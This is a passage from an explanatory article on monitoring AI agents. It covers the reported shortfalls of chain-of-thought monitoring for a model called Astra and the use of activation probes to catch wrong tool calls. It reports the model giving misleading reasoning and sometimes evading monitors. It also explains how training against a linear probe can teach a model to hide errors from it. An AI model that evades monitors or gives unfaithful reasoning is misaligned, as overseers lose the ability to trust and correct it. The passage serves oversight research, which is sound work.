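OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of Astra's decline under ordinary conditions to shorter reasoning, which often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs and is sometimes empty. Most of the difference between Astra and its predecessor disappeared when both wrote at length, but it remained in tests of destructive actions and on some health questions. On those questions, a planted change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers acknowledged the change more often than its predecessor's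 did. Overall, monitors that read only actions and answers did better with Astra than with its predecessor.

OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors, mostly when testers told it to, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. OpenAI called for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought, and the system card lists activation monitoring as one option. Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts worried Astra's looped architecture, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly, would set a precedent for models whose reasoning people can't read at all.

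Probes would be most valuable when the model writes little or gives a misleading reason. The GLM result suggests they can work without written reasoning. But outside researchers can't test this on Astra, because they have no access to its hidden states.

### What a probe needs

Even with an open-weight model, getting the hidden states can take extra work. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* generated its calls with vLLM, software that at the time gave access only to the last layer. The best probes used earlier layers, so the researchers had to replay the finished calls. A live monitor would need to replay each call too, or use software that exposes every layer.

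A probe also needs labelled examples, including enough mistakes. On 750 tasks per model, the better models each made fewer than 100 wrong calls. Measuring the gap between tool vectors takes only two or three example requests per tool, but an operator still needs known errors to choose a threshold. Labels are easy to collect when a program can check the outcome, as with file changes, but harder when a call runs without an error and looks up the wrong customer.

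Changes to the model can make a probe unreliable. Vectors from Gemma had no effect in Qwen, so switching to another model family requires new vectors. Smaller changes may do less damage. In middle layers, tool vectors from a base model kept most of their accuracy on the instruction-tuned version. Sarfati's first probe, trained when the agent still had its editing tool, scored 0.940 on the later test without retraining, though the model was the same in both cases. After a model update, an operator should at least test the old probe on new labelled calls before relying on it.

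### Training against the probe

If a probe detects wrong calls, developers may want to train the model to trigger the probe less often. The model can do this by making fewer wrong calls, or by changing its hidden states so that the probe misses the wrong calls it still makes. A linear probe measures only one direction in the hidden state, so training could lower the probe's score by shifting the state along that direction, while the information that leads to the wrong call remains in the thousands of other directions.

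*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) summarises experiments in which training with a lie detector made models either more honest or better at evading the detector, depending on the set-up. In reinforcement learning, models learned to evade ordinary linear probes, but probes that combine many tokens through attention, or use the highest score of any token, were harder to evade.

A probe that only blocks calls puts no such pressure on the model, as long as developers keep the probe's scores out of training. The pressure can return indirectly if they train on runs the probe let through, or repeatedly pick the model version that sets off the fewest alarms. To find out whether fewer alarms mean fewer mistakes, developers need to check the actual results of a sample of calls, including calls that raised no alarm.
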